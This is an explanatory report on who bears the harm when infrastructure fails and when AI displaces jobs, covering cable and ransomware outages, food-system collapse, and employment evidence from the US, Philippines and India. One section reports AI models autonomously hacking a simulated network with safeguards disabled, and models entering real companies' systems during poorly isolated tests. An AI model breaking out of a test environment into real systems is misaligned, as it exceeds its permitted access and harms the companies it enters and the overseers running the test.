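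Poor countries depend more on digital systems every year, which weakens the argument that their low dependence makes them less fragile. On 14 March 2024, four of the undersea internet cables along Africa's west coast broke near Côte d'Ivoire, probably because of an underwater landslide. Connectivity fell to about 4% of normal in Côte d'Ivoire, 14% in Benin, 17% in Liberia and 25% in Ghana, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. Banks as far away as Nigeria had trouble serving customers.

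Within days, engineers rerouted some traffic through other cables, including a new one owned by Google, but full repairs took weeks. Few repair ships serve African waters. A rich country with a dozen cables may be barely affected when one breaks, so countries that use the internet less can still lose far more of their service, and for longer. Poor people are exposed too, because many West Africans who have never had a bank account keep their savings on a mobile phone and would be unable to spend the money during a long failure.

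In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry, locked its files and demanded a ransom, which the government refused to pay. The attack spread to more than two dozen public bodies. The tax and customs systems were down for about two months, so officials processed imports and exports on paper while perishable goods waited at the border. In May the new president declared a national emergency. A second group then attacked the public health service, which switched off its digital records and postponed tens of thousands of appointments. Thousands of teachers were paid late or received the wrong amount.

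Costa Rica is a middle-income country with a good public health service, and it had succeeded in digitising its government, so the attackers had more to disable. The failure lasted far longer than the CrowdStrike outage. Large American companies had staff and contractors who could repair thousands of machines over a weekend, while Costa Rica relied on help from the United States, Spain and Microsoft. Patients who could afford a private clinic could avoid some of the delay.

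The more a country depends on a particular supplier, cable or grid, the more exposed it is when that system fails. Rich countries are often more dependent, but they also have more of the money, spare equipment and skilled people needed to recover.

### How AI could cause a larger failure

None of these failures came close to the thresholds for a catastrophe. AI could cause a larger failure if it made serious attacks cheap enough to carry out in many places at once.

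On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its tests of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had followed many standard security practices and had not planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing costs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

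AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks. No defenders were trying to remove the models, and a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than the testers had intended. A company's network also differs from the equipment that controls a power grid. But in the summer of 2026 models had already entered real companies' systems during badly isolated tests, so they can break in outside simulations too.

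The price affects who would suffer. When an attack needs a skilled team for several weeks, attackers choose targets worth the expense, such as banks, large companies and hostile governments. At $168 an attempt, a rural clinic or a small town's water company becomes worth attacking too. These organisations are the least able to hire security staff, and they are the ones poorer people use.

Safeguards on commercial models slow this spread only while attackers have no good alternative. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, including its safeguards. According to AISI, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in tests of hacking ability in 2025, and the gap later narrowed. AISI does not know whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly with the more recent jumps in ability.

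So far, the attacks officials have seen are less dramatic than the tests. In September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, though all of them exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agency told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and thought China best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Governments and companies with less money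 than Britain's presumably rely on cheap technology even more.

If thousands of companies hand their accounts, deliveries and customer service to AI systems from a few providers, one bad update could stop all of them at once, without any attack. CrowdStrike's customers could at least fall back on staff who remembered how to do the work by hand, but a company that had dismissed those staff would have to wait for its provider to fix the problem. Businesses in poorer countries that rent the same models would also have to wait, and might get support later than other customers.

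Broken cryptography could also make many systems fail together. Banks use it to check that a payment order is genuine, and computers use it to check that a software update comes from its maker. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies describe no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

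That is a fast schedule for two very rich technology companies. A ministry that runs old software on donated computers may need many years, and some equipment in power stations and factories was not built to accept new cryptography. If attackers find the same weaknesses, the slowest organisations will still be exposed. Upgrading their own systems would not fully protect the rich, since a bank in London that has replaced its cryptography still exchanges payments with banks that have not.

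A successful attack on a grid may cause only a short outage. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. More automated grids may be harder to restore manually. The worst case is physical damage to large transformers, which are often made to order and take 12 to 24 months to replace.

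### Harvests after a global loss of infrastructure

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests would change if electricity failed worldwide and stayed off. It lists coordinated cyberattacks, solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and an extreme pandemic as possible causes, but does not estimate how likely any of them is. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) includes AI among the possible causes of an abrupt global food shock.

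The model covers wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories that people eat. In the first year farmers still have diesel for their machines, because the world's stocks (about 147 million tonnes) exceed what farming uses in a year (about 111 million tonnes of oil products). They have only a little over a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, however, and pumps that need electricity or fuel stop at once. From the second year the diesel, fertiliser and pesticide are gone. Farmers then work with people and animals, and fertilise with manure. The estimated falls in yield are:

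| Region | First year | From the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | about 26% | about 26% |
| Asia | about 32% | about 32% |
| Europe and South America | about 25% | about 44% |
| North America and Oceania | about 30% | about 48% |

The figures for Africa and Asia average both phases, which differ little there. Yields could fall by 75% in parts of central Europe.

Farms that use little fertiliser and machinery lose least because they have little to lose. In the model, the expected yield μ depends on a farm's inputs and growing conditions (x₁, x₂ and so on) through

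ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

If a farm loses an input completely, its yield is multiplied by e^(−βx), where x is the amount it used before. A farm that used none has x = 0, so its yield stays the same. Machinery has the largest effect on soybeans. Other things being equal, a mechanised farm that loses its machines keeps about 64% of its soybean crop, while a farmer who already works with oxen keeps all of it.

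Poverty does not always protect people in this way. Farmers in southern India, many of them poor, rely on powered pumps and would suffer large losses in the first year, as would farmers along the Nile. Africa as a whole would do no better than Europe in the first year, and would have an advantage only once the rich countries' stocks ran out.

The evidence for Africa is also the weakest. Moersdorf and colleagues had to discard many African areas when they fitted the model, because data on machinery and pesticides were missing. The model also predicts low yields poorly, tending to overestimate them, so it may understate losses on the poorest farms. It leaves out disruption to seed supplies, which would probably increase losses, especially on industrial farms, since many buy new seed from large companies every year. An earlier estimate of the worldwide fall, based on pre-industrial yields, was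 60%.

### Imported food, fuel and medicine

A region that loses a smaller percentage of its harvest can still be left with less food. American farmers harvest about 11 tonnes of maize per hectare, compared with about 2 tonnes in sub-Saharan Africa. If maize yields fell by the continental averages, an American hectare would still produce 5.7 tonnes after a 48% loss, and an African hectare 1.5 tonnes after a 26% loss.

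Trade widens the difference. A poor country that grows 70% of its food and imports the rest would have 52% of its former supply if its harvest fell by 26% and imports stopped. A rich exporter that grows one and a half times what it eats could lose 48% of its harvest and still have 78% of its former supply if it stopped exporting. It could also give people the grain it now feeds to animals. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that governments might ban exports out of fear that they could not buy food later, which would cause hunger even if the world had enough food. The world's food reserves typically last only four to seven months.

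Prices would rise long before supplies ran out. If food prices doubled, a household that spent half its income on food would have to spend all of it to buy the same amount, while one that spent a tenth would have to spend a fifth. Many African countries also import nearly all their petrol and diesel, and most of their medicines. About 20 million Africans take daily HIV drugs, most of which are made in India, and the virus usually returns within weeks when someone stops taking them. A diabetic in Germany who depends on insulin would be in equal danger without it, but probably lives closer to a factory or a well-stocked warehouse.

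Whether rich or poor countries would suffer more therefore depends largely on transport. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport keeps working, so that farmers receive supplies and food reaches consumers. If ships and lorries still ran, exporters such as the United States could feed their own people, and importing countries would depend on their willingness to sell. If transport stopped, people in American cities might starve even though the country's grain silos were full, since fewer than 2% of Americans work in farming. Roughly half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa live in the countryside, and many of them grow some of what they eat. But a family in a Lagos slum has to buy its food, as a family in Chicago does, and has less money.

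At first, a rich family could use its money to buy food and move to a place that still had some. Then its wealth would become hard to use, because its shares and deposits exist as records in computers that no longer run. Software engineers and other well-paid professionals would also lose their incomes, and few of them can farm. Officeholders would be better placed if people still obeyed them, because somebody would have to decide who received the remaining diesel and grain. As in wartime Japan, controlling rations could become more valuable than owning assets.

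## Job losses in rich countries: office workers, manual workers and owners of capital

When companies replace staff with AI, banks, power grids and courts keep working. Mass job losses could therefore impoverish many people while the economy grew and wealth remained as useful as before. How people fare depends mainly on whether they live on wages or on income from capital, such as dividends and rent. Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States, which has detailed payroll and survey data.

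### Measuring which jobs AI can affect

Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings many later studies use, had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software:

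exposure = (tasks the model alone speeds up + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

These ratings describe what AI could do, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measure what people already use its model Claude for. Their exposure score is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people often use Claude, with a task counted at half if Claude mostly assists. An accountant who spends 40% of the week on tasks Claude does outright and 20% on tasks where it assists would score 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that exposure on this measure averages 0.22 in management, professional, sales and office jobs and 0.01 in all others.

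Earlier machines mostly replaced people on low or middling pay. Industrial robots took over factory work, and computers took over routine clerical work such as typing and bookkeeping. Language models learn from text, so they are best at reading and writing documents or code, and much of that work pays well. In Massenkoff and McCrory's study, the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI earn 47% more on average than workers with no exposure, and are nearly four times as likely to hold graduate degrees, according to Blockchain News. The unexposed workers include cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

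Low-paid workers may lose more jobs than well-paid workers, even though many well-paid jobs are highly exposed to AI. For example, a law firm may keep a lawyer whose work AI speeds up but lay off its receptionist. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that more than 70% of employment in shrinking occupations could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce. This forecast includes other kinds of automation and wider economic trends, but it also reflects the low pay and exposed jobs of office support staff and shop assistants.

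The effect on workers depends partly on whether AI replaces people at a task or assists them. A hospital might let AI record patients' vital signs and draft discharge instructions for a nurse to check, but the nurse would still have to bathe the patients. About half of the use of Claude's chat website looks like replacement, compared with roughly three-quarters of the use by companies that connect Claude to their own software. Pay may rise if AI takes over the easy tasks, because the remaining work needs more expertise, but it falls if AI takes over the expert ones.

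AI could do most of the work in an occupation without reducing the number of workers if demand grew enough. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong about*). Employers would then need as many workers as before only if customers bought about ten times as much.

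### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest sign of an effect comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in a given month, in the records of the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. It grew by about 10% in the rest. Compared with where it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs was short by

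1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the firms grew. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and they adjusted the number of workers more than base pay. The declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Young workers may be more affected because AI is better at the written knowledge that graduates bring from university than at what people learn on the job.

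Other researchers also find a shortage of new jobs. The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had stayed on its 2005–19 path, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). That estimate assumes the earlier trend would have continued, but white-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

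In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs any faster.

### Studies that find no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, using the survey behind the official US unemployment rate. This group's rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant rise. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking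 for one added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

In October the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had likewise found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg contrasts this with Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Overall hiring has held up too, with 165,000 new US jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report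 amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

The studies conflict partly because they count different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café reduces the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a comparison between occupations can miss graduates who have never had a job. An effect that built up gradually from 2023 would also be partly present in the earlier summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison.

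A national survey includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect. The test that Anthropic's economists used in March would clearly have detected a doubling of unemployment in the most exposed jobs, from 3% to 6%, according to Fortune (2026), but a hiring slowdown could be much smaller. The ADP sample is far larger, but it overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found is smaller in national surveys and shrinks when they account for education, and that some differences in trend began before ChatGPT. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

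Remote work is the main rival explanation. The economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduate unemployment to jobs that people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after adjusting for remote work, but the two explanations are hard to separate because many of the same jobs are done on a screen.

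Weak demand for workers in general also plays a part. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, find that job-finding fell most among people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI, but that less-exposed workers account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, which EPI's *Class of 2026* treats as evidence against AI as the main cause. That evidence is weaker if graduates who can't find graduate-level work are taking jobs that those young people would otherwise have had.

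Together, the results suggest a real fall in hiring for junior jobs exposed to AI, and that AI is one cause, though its share of the fall is uncertain. So far, the fall has hurt some young people trying to enter these professions but has mostly spared established professionals.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, model what larger effects would do to the US economy. They multiply the share of all work that AI can do by the share of cases in which people use it. In their extreme scenario these are 50% and 60%, so AI takes part in 30% of all work. In the model, companies give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. "Office" in this table covers management, professional, sales and clerical jobs. Changes in output, wages and capital income are relative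 to an economy without AI.

| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Total output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Office wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among office workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

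Manual workers gain in the model because their work complements office work. If architects' designs become cheap, more people commission buildings, and builders can charge more. Office workers cannot easily move into manual jobs, so manual workers' pay stays high.

In the model, the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) starts at 60%. In the extreme scenario it falls by a quarter, to 45%, while output grows by about a third. Workers as a whole therefore earn about as much as they would have without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and owners of capital receive all the extra output. On another measure, the US labour share was already at a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

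These results depend on a few assumptions. If companies cannot add computers and data centres quickly, the owners of existing ones earn more, and the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9% lower than it would be without AI. If companies can add them without limit, it ends up 30% higher. Office workers' wages might also adjust faster than assumed. If pay is fully flexible, office wages fall by 42% but only 2.6% of office workers are unemployed.

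The model also treats office workers, a category covering 62% of US workers, as a single group in which surgeons and cashiers earn the same wage. It therefore cannot show whether the losses would fall on the elite or on badly paid people who work at a till or a desk. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed the work doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, asks what all the extra output would be used for if so many people were out of work. He expects painful changes and lower pay for some workers, spread over years or decades, but no lasting mass unemployment.

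### The professional and the owner

AI can hurt people with high salaries while benefiting people with large fortunes. Suppose a professional earns $200,000 in pay and $20,000 from investments, while an owner earns $2 million from capital. If pay in exposed jobs halves and capital income rises by 40%, the professional's income falls from $220,000 to $128,000 and the owner's rises to $2.8 million. The owner's income goes from about nine times the professional's to about 22 times.

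Some professionals have enough capital to gain overall. With these percentages, a person with pay W and capital income K breaks even when 0.4K equals 0.5W, which means K is 1.25W. Someone paid $200,000 would need $250,000 a year from capital, or about $3.8 million of assets at the 6.5% return that Korinek and colleagues use. A senior partner in a law firm might have that much, but most of the firm's younger lawyers do not.

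The owner might not gain 40% either. Capital income grows by 81% in the extreme scenario, but largely because people pay to build more capital. The net return on each dollar rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, so an owner who saved nothing extra would earn about 28% more. Owners could also make bad investments, such as office buildings that nobody rents or shares in AI companies bought at the top of a bubble. But a diversified owner would probably gain from the process that costs the professional half a salary. Job losses alone therefore give the owners of AI companies little selfish reason to slow down.

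### How the losses would spread

Some displaced professionals would find other work. In normal times, about 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who find work take manual or service jobs, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. Displaced professionals would more often compete for lower-level office jobs. A lawyer might take a paralegal's job, and the paralegal might then have to look for clerical work. The people at the end of this chain, who have the fewest qualifications, could lose their jobs even if AI never did any of their tasks.

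Workers in shrinking occupations can also find it hard to move into growing ones. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

Professionals also pay for other people's work. A family whose income falls by $92,000 may dismiss its cleaner, stop eating out and postpone a new kitchen. The economist Enrico Moretti estimated that each new high-tech job in an American city supports about five others there, though later estimates are lower. The 34% rise in manual wages comes from Korinek and colleagues' model, which leaves out this loss of demand. In a city full of programmers, manual workers might well lose more from the fall in demand than they gain from cheaper design.

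It is less clear whether tax revenue would shrink. Suppose a government takes 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income. In the extreme scenario, its revenue falls from 21% of output to just under 20%, but because output is so much larger, it collects nearly a quarter more money than it would have without AI. Revenue could still fall if unemployment caused a recession, or if owners avoided tax on their gains. Rich countries without large AI companies also lose taxable income to other countries. When a firm in Milan replaces its staff with an American AI service, for example, part of the income that Italy used to tax as wages becomes profit in California.

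Manual workers' jobs would be safe only until robots could do them cheaply. All three scenarios exclude advances in robotics and end in 2030. Restrepo (2025) considers the extreme case where computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

A tiny share of a much larger economy could still be a decent income. If the labour share fell from 60% to 6% while output per person grew tenfold, the average wage would be unchanged. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are. In either case, people with only their labour to sell would have a much smaller share of income than people with capital or land.

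### Savings, homes and unemployment insurance

Professionals are more exposed to AI than manual workers, but they usually have more savings to live on. The professional's $20,000 of investment income implies assets of about $300,000, enough to replace the lost $100,000 of pay for three years. A manual worker with $2,000 in the bank and expenses of $3,000 a month would run out of money in under three weeks. The owner has about $31 million and could live on it indefinitely.

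For many families, the main financial reserve is a house. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median US homeowner had a net worth of about $396,000 and the median renter about $10,000. But a house is a poor reserve when the neighbours lose their jobs at the same time. A family with a $1 million house and a $700,000 mortgage has $300,000 of equity, and would lose two-thirds of it if so many local professionals had to sell that prices fell by 20%. Renters have no home equity to lose, and their rent might fall.

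Unemployment insurance replaces a larger share of low pay than of high pay. US states typically pay about half of a person's former wage, up to a cap, usually for no more than 26 weeks. California has long capped its benefit at $450 a week, which is 12% of the professional's former pay. A worker who earned $600 a week would get about $300. Germany pays 60% of previous take-home pay, or 67% to parents, usually for up to a year.

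None of this does much to help the people AI seems to have affected first. Graduates who have never worked generally cannot claim unemployment insurance in the United States, and few of them own homes. Those with well-off parents can live at home or take an unpaid internship, but others may have student debt and no family support.

Manual and service workers also have less secure jobs to begin with. In an average month of the 2010s, 1.84% of them became unemployed, compared with 0.84% of office workers. Long spells without work would be new to many professionals, but the poorest workers have the least to live on when they lose their jobs.

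### Whether losses among professionals would bring faster help

Some people expect governments to act quickly if lawyers and programmers lose their jobs, because professionals vote, donate to campaigns and know officials. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that when affluent and poor Americans disagree, policy follows the affluent far more closely. By "affluent" he meant people around the top tenth of incomes, a description that fits well-paid professionals better than billionaires. Critics reply that affluent and poor Americans agree on most issues.

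The slow response to lost factory jobs supports the argument. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated roughly 2 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, by one well-known estimate, and most of the affected regions never received much compensation. In contrast, Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system in October 2008, less than three weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers failed.

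The US response to the COVID-19 pandemic is evidence that governments can act quickly on job losses even when many of the victims are low-paid. More than 20 million Americans lost their jobs in April 2020, many of them waiters, hotel staff and shop workers. Congress had already added $600 a week to unemployment benefits in late March, so many low-paid workers received more than they had earned at work. Politicians acted because the losses were sudden and enormous, and nobody could blame the people who lost their jobs.

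The political response to AI job losses might be slow even if professionals are harmed. A company that stops hiring graduates doesn't create a group of dismissed workers, and economists can argue for years about the cause. Many professionals would also keep their jobs and see their shares rise, which would divide them politically. But if the extreme scenario arrived within four years, 18% unemployment among office workers would be very hard to ignore.

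The help might also go mainly to the people who had demanded it. Professional bodies could lobby for rules that require a human lawyer or doctor to approve an AI's work, which would not help a cleaner whose clients had lost their jobs. In June 2026 Amodei called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Wage insurance pays part of the difference between an old wage and a new one. At a rate of 50% with no cap, someone whose pay fell from $200,000 to $60,000 would receive $70,000 a year, while someone whose pay fell from $30,000 to $25,000 would receive $2,500. A basic income would give both the same amount.

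Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. According to Irwin and Brown, he reasons that workers can demand better pay when they have other offers. Either approach would be expensive. In the extreme scenario, keeping office workers' total income at its level without AI would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, America's pension and health programmes for older people. After paying for this, the rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off. But the owners who receive most of the gains would have to accept the taxes, and people in other countries who do outsourced office work for American companies would have no vote on whether to include them.

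## Job losses in poorer countries: outsourced services in the Philippines and India

The Philippines and India depend on foreign customers for millions of their better-paid jobs, and those customers decide whether to automate the work. Both countries could therefore lose these jobs to AI, even though AI can do a smaller share of the work in poor countries than in rich ones.

### Why exposure is lower in poorer countries

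In 2024 economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. The 2025 estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, cover only exposure to generative AI. They are lower but rank the country groups in the same order (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, *Disruption without Dividend?*, 2026). The figures for ChatGPT come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* and understate use in upper-middle-income countries because data for China are poor.

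| Country group | Jobs exposed to generative AI | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 34% | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle income | 25% | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle income | 20% | 4.7% |
| Low income | 11% | 0.7% |

Exposure differs between countries mostly because people do different jobs. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Many of them farm, sell goods or serve food, and a language model can't do physical work such as weeding. College graduates have similar exposure across countries, at 32.5% in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones.

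The balance of risk and benefit also seems to favour poorer countries. AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). It could make workers much more productive in another 16.2% of jobs, close to the 18.7% in rich countries.

Gmyrek and colleagues doubt that poorer countries will get the gains from AI along with the job losses. In the 49 countries they studied, AI could assist workers in 442 million jobs, but 67 million of those workers have no internet access. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3% of shop assistants have internet access. Clerks and other office workers whom AI could replace are much more likely to be online, so job losses might come before the gains. The risk may be even greater than this suggests, because an employer with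 internet access could replace clerks who have none.

The same researchers also give a reason to expect smaller effects. People in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich countries, so standard measures overstate their exposure to AI. This overstatement is smaller for programmers in Bengaluru, whose work is often much the same as that of programmers in Boston.

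### Call centres in the Philippines

About 1.82 million Filipinos, or 3.7% of the country's workers, worked in services delivered over the internet and telephone, according to a World Bank case study cited in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). About 1.6 million of them worked in call centres and similar customer service. Exports of these services grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, more than a quarter of the country's total exports. Three-quarters of the clients are American.

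A new call-center agent in Manila usually earns somewhat more than the legal minimum, which was about 18,000 pesos ($310) a month for full-time work in 2025. The job is good by local standards, because it pays well above what most farm workers earn and often includes private health insurance, but it does not make the agent part of an elite.

AI can already make agents faster. In a well-known trial, whose participants worked mostly in the Philippines, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised customer-service agents' output by 15%. If the number of calls stayed the same, companies would need

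1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 13%

fewer agents, or about 210,000 of the 1.6 million. They would need just as many as before if lower prices brought in 15% more calls. AI that handles whole calls could eliminate far more jobs, and extra demand would be less likely to make up for them.

By late 2025 there was little sign of a collapse in employment. Two-thirds of the exporting firms in the World Bank study were introducing AI, but only a quarter had seen a change in the kinds of jobs they offered. The industry's association expected employment to reach about 1.9 million that year. A decline could be hard to notice at first, because agents often leave these jobs and a company can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing those who leave.

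### Software services in India

India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, according to its trade association, Nasscom. That is about 1% of Indian workers, but the industry exported about $224 billion of services, roughly 27% of the country's total exports. If AI destroyed half of that trade, the loss in a single year would exceed $100 billion, the threshold Saeri and colleagues use for a catastrophic harm.

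New graduates at the large outsourcing companies typically start on 25,000 to 33,000 rupees a month, and starting pay has barely risen in over a decade. The average salaried Indian earns about 21,000 a month, and a casual labourer about 430 rupees for each day of work. Experienced engineers earn several times the starting salary, enough to buy a flat and pay for private schools.

Hiring has weakened, but not at every company. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of these companies, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, mostly among middle and senior staff. It blamed a skills mismatch, not AI. Its workforce fell from about 613,000 in June to 582,000 in December. Its rival Infosys still planned to hire 20,000 graduates that year, and Nasscom expected the industry as a whole to grow slightly.

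Job advertisements give stronger evidence that AI is involved. The World Bank reports that generative AI has reduced monthly listings in South Asia by about 20% for the white-collar jobs it can most easily replace. The slowdown was greater at the local offices of multinationals than at firms with no foreign customers, which is what we would expect if global companies can move automated work across borders more easily. A study of 84 economies found a clear fall in advertisements for replaceable work in rich countries but no statistically significant fall elsewhere. Both findings could be true, because a sharp decline in a few export jobs may not show up in an average over many countries.

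Fewer job advertisements do not always mean fewer jobs, since firms also advertise less when fewer staff leave. In a 2026 World Bank survey of six developing countries, including India, firms expected on average to employ more people in three years' time. But the survey covered factories and building companies as well as services, and an Indian software firm may not know what its American customers are planning. Research is divided on whether AI increases or reduces the outsourcing of services.

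### How a country can lose without automating anything

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI could reverse much of what developing countries have gained from world trade. They reasoned that AI reduces the need for the labour and raw materials that poorer countries sell, and tends to give a few leading companies most of the market. A poor country could therefore become poorer in absolute terms because of technological progress elsewhere.

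Export prices are one way this could happen. Suppose a country earns 10% of its income by selling services abroad and spends another 10% on imports. If AI halves the price of the services and makes the imports 20% cheaper, the change in what the country can afford is roughly

0.10 × (−50%) − 0.10 × (−20%) = −3%.

The country loses even if every worker stays employed. If service exports disappeared altogether, fewer dollars would come in and the currency would probably weaken. The Philippines imports much of its fuel and rice, so even labourers who don't use computers would then pay more for both. Families who receive dollars from relatives abroad would gain from the weaker currency.

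Cheap labour also becomes less of an advantage when each job needs less labour. If an American bank can hire call agents for $20 an hour at home or $8 in Manila, hiring in Manila saves it $1,200 on 100 hours of calls. If AI takes over 80 of those hours at $1 each, the bank needs people for only 20 hours, and hiring in Manila saves it only $240. A manager worried about security or complaints might then bring the remaining work home.

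A similar argument applies to factories. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites an estimate that Bangladesh could lose 60% of its roughly 4 million garment jobs, or 2.4 million, to automation by 2030. The estimate covers automation inside Bangladeshi factories, not production moving back to rich countries, which has been slow. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then closed both by 2020 and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia. Cheaper and more capable robots could change this. The World Bank projects that AI would affect about 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 if it improves moderately, and over half if it can also do routine manual work.

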